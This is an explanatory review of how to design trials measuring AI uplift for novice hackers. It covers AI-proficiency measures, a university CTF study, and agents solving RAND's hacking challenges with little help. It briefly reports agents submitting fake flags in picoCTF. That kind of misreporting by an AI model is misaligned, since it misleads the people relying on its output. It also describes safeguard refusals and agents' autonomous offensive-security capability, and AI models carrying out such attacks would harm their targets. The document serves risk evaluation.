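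Adjusting for AI proficiency differs a little from adjusting for hacking skill, because proficiency should matter only to people who have the AI. Suppose half of a trial's novices are proficient, but by chance 60% of those in the AI arm are. With the success rates in the first table, the AI arm succeeds 38% of the time and the control arm 10%, an uplift of 28 points. Reweighting the AI arm so that half of it is proficient corrects the uplift to 25 points. Researchers need to measure proficiency in both arms to know the right share.

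### Training changes the question

Training everyone to use the AI changes what the trial measures. The trial would then estimate what people could do once they had learned to use the AI, rather than what happens when they get access to it with whatever proficiency they already have. If training raised the less proficient novices in the first table from 20% to 40%, the average uplift for novices would rise from 25 to 35 points, even though the AI had not changed.

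A government that wants to know about attacks next month needs the first figure, while a company deciding whether to release a model that people will use for years may care more about the second. One of the practitioners complained that studies often confuse the two. Researchers with the resources could randomly assign some participants in the AI arm to training and report both results.

Brief instruction may not be enough. In a live CTF described below, participants watched a two-minute video about their AI assistant, and the organisers told them not to tackle several challenges in one conversation, but some inexperienced AI users did so anyway. Practice with feedback is probably better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found tentative signs that people and AI worked better together in studies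 where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. This suggests giving participants in a hacking trial practice tasks in which the AI is sometimes wrong and they find out when. The tasks shouldn't involve hacking, because the training would then also raise the skill that defines the tiers.

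### Questions and written tests

Asking about past use is the easiest way to measure AI proficiency. Researchers can ask which tools someone has used in the past month, how often, and whether they have used agents that run commands or only chatbots. These questions have factual answers, but they measure exposure rather than skill. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish emails every day may never have checked a command it suggested.

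Self-ratings of AI skill seem to be nearly useless. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that compared self-ratings with scores on tests of AI knowledge. The average correlation was 0.055 (95% CI −0.05 to 0.16). Even at the top of that range, self-ratings would explain less than 3% of the variation in test scores. All three studies came from one research programme, and the largest reports a correlation and a p-value that don't match, so the exact figure is uncertain. But in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills also predicted neither how they managed their use of a chatbot nor how well they did on a science task. Self-ratings of programming skill did much better in the German study described earlier.

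Written tests are more promising. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) developed a test with 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI and gave it to 83 students with healthcare backgrounds. The students then interpreted charts of nurses' teamwork, first alone and later with a chatbot. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the test did 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot (p = 0.04), after adjustment for their solo results, skill at reading charts and self-rated skill with ChatGPT. The self-rating had no significant relationship with performance.

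That is a modest effect in a small sample. Skill at reading charts predicted results more strongly (0.32), so knowing the subject mattered at least as much as knowing about AI. General ability could also explain part of the link, because the only control for it was weak: the students' solo results barely predicted their results with the chatbot.

The test would need changes for a hacking trial. A quarter of its questions are about ethics, including one on the copyright of AI-generated images, which has little to do with whether someone can direct an attack. It is also most precise for people with below-average knowledge, so it would be less precise at distinguishing between the keen AI users who are likely to volunteer.

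No written test covers the skills that matter most when working with agents. Verí reviewed 24 publications up to August 2026 and found no validated test of whether a person can direct an agent well. Directing an agent well includes limiting what it may change, noticing when new evidence has made its plan obsolete, returning to an earlier working state after a mistake, and checking whether it has finished when it says it has.

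### A short practical task

Researchers can measure these skills more directly by watching people use the AI. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson and Weidmann, 2026) did this for "vibe coding", in which people build software by describing what they want instead of editing the code. Eight experts helped choose the tasks, and 100 students completed them in an environment modelled on commercial tools. Students with better writing skills did better, as did those with stronger results in computer science. The link with computer science remained after the researchers accounted for general cognitive skills.

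A practical test of AI proficiency therefore partly measures technical knowledge. If a hacking trial used a coding task for this test, participants with strong technical backgrounds would tend to score well on both baseline measures, and researchers would find it hard to separate the two. An office task would reduce the overlap. For example, participants could have 20 minutes to get an agent to merge two customer lists containing a few records that the agent is likely to match wrongly. Halfway through, researchers could tell them that one list is out of date. Researchers would score the final list and whether each participant changed the plan and caught the wrong matches.

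Nobody has validated such a task for hacking trials. Researchers could check it with little extra work by correlating its scores with results in each arm. The correlation should be much lower in the control arm than in the AI arm. If it isn't, the task is mostly measuring general ability.

### Prior AI use and working style in a live CTF

The closest evidence on skill with AI tools in hacking comes from *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), which studied 41 of the 95 players in a 24-hour university CTF with 17 new challenges. Most of the 41 were undergraduates. The researchers gave them an assistant that offered Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and recorded the conversations.

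Before the event, players rated their knowledge of CTF subjects and reported how many security challenges they had solved with AI. Those who reported both kinds of expertise generally scored highest. Among players with AI expertise but little CTF knowledge, 91% solved more than one challenge, compared with 15% of those with neither. Only one of the three players with CTF knowledge but little AI experience solved more than one. Tang and colleagues conclude that AI expertise can partly make up for a lack of CTF knowledge.

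The question doesn't isolate AI proficiency, because someone who has solved more than ten security challenges with AI has also practised solving security challenges. Everyone could use the assistant, so the results don't show how the same players would have done without it. The percentages also conflict with the paper's breakdown of participants, which lists 22 players with low AI expertise and 22 with low CTF expertise. If only three of the players with low AI expertise had CTF knowledge, the other 19 had neither, which leaves three with AI expertise alone. A group of three can't produce a figure of 91%. The researchers may have used different cut-offs for different comparisons.

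The conversation logs are more informative about working style, and they show that players predicted their own poorly. Before the event, 80% expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and about 60% expected to work with it to refine its ideas. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the AI to solve it. Most had said they would rather understand a command before running it, but they typically reported its output to the AI within 23 seconds and rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's commands. A questionnaire about working style would have recorded intentions that players did not follow during the competition.

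Players with more AI expertise used recognised prompting techniques more often (66% against 23%) and succeeded in more of the tasks whose outcome was clear (62% against 27%). They also ran into fewer AI errors. Less experienced AI users made 91% of the requests that safeguards blocked, and one of them asked outright for a target's social security number. Refusals also slowed people down in the RAND trial, so AI proficiency may have affected how much help its participants got. However, a single researcher classified the logs, and prompting style could reflect technical knowledge as well as skill with AI.

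### When an agent solves the task for anyone

Skill with AI tools matters less if the AI needs hardly any direction. When Sperisen and colleagues retested the RAND trial's challenges using Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no real knowledge of hacking into their prompts and stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

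No novices took part in this retest, so the conclusion that they could now solve the challenges is an inference, though a reasonable one, since the prompts required no expertise. A novice would still have to install Claude Code, but Sperisen and colleagues note that chatbots can help with that. One model also used progress that another had left on a target, which saved time and money. Anyone who repeats the exercise should reset the machines between runs so that leftover progress doesn't make later runs look faster and cheaper.

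If every participant had such an agent, novices and experts would both solve nearly every task, so their scores would be similar. As with the pre-test ceiling described earlier, this wouldn't show that they were equally capable, because experts could still do much better on harder tasks.

To find out whether hacking skill still matters, researchers need tasks that agents don't always solve. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated networks that require longer attacks, of 32 and seven steps. Agents got further when they had more computing power per attempt, so a trial should give every participant the same amount. Otherwise, a gap between tiers could reflect who used more. But Sperisen and colleagues expect agents to master undefended networks soon as well. They recommend adding defenders who can detect an attack and respond. This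 costs more and makes results depend on the defenders' skill, so a trial would also have to balance the defenders between its arms.

### Does hacking skill still matter?

The case that hacking skill stops mattering rests mainly on agents that do skilled work with almost no help. The RAND retest is one example. Another is *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine AI models the two programs from the reverse engineering study by Basque and colleagues. The prompt described the challenge but suggested no strategy. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the best human participants, and statistical analysis ruled out a human advantage of more than one point. In the university CTF, the best agent was told little more than to solve the challenge, and would have come second among the human teams at a cost of under $100.

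In all of these tests, however, the researchers or organisers had already chosen the target. In the CTFs, agents also knew they had succeeded once they had a correct flag. The reverse engineering study used small programs. Doria and colleagues estimate that between 2% and 39% of real programs, depending on the type, are too large for a model to read all at once, even with a one-million-token limit. Agents can still analyse these programs by reading selectively, but doing so is harder.

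The opposing view is that people still need hacking skill to choose targets, check the AI's output and recover when it fails. Recovery has the most evidence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI classifier to rate how well each user understood the task. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

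These sessions involved coding and other office work, not hacking. The classifier also judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user may have looked more expert because the session went well. But the comparison accounted for the type of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation, so differences in the tasks people chose are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Most of the benefit came from basic competence. Across all sessions, verified success rose from 15% for novices to 28–33% for users at intermediate level and above.

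In a direct example from hacking, the best agent in the university CTF failed five challenges, and its developers later retried them with a person watching and occasionally intervening. This time the agent solved two of them, which would have put it in first place. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. Someone with reverse engineering experience told it to read the code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look more widely through the program. But nobody tested whether a novice's hints, or another attempt without hints, would have worked as well.

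Evidence about how well AI agents recover from errors goes out of date quickly. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes the International AI Safety Report's early 2026 view that agents could fail to recover from simple errors without a person. In RAND's retest that spring, hung processes were the only problem that needed human help.

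The evidence on checking output is weaker. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that non-experts lack the skill to judge what an AI produces, but it doesn't measure this. The picoCTF teams whose agents submitted fake flags show that unchecked output can be wrong, though an expert in a hurry might have submitted them too. In the university CTF, even players with high CTF and AI expertise usually ran the AI's commands immediately instead of using that expertise to check them.

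Choosing where to attack has barely been studied, because most tests provide the target. In one comparison described by SC Media, an agent spent an hour and about 500 actions on a system without finding its weakness. A human analyst searched more thoroughly, found an exposed management page that still used its default password, and gained full access within about five minutes. The researchers concluded that human direction and AI execution work best together. This was a single case, and a newer agent might well have found the page.

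For self-contained tasks like RAND's challenges, the evidence suggests that hacking skill no longer matters much. Skill probably still helps in attacks where someone has to pick a target and deal with setbacks, but the best figures come from coding. A trial could test this by giving all participants the same agent and a network that has several possible targets, no flag to confirm success, and a defence that blocks the most obvious route. In Anthropic's data, skill made the most difference between complete beginners and people with basic competence. If that also holds for hacking, researchers should take most care to separate those two groups.
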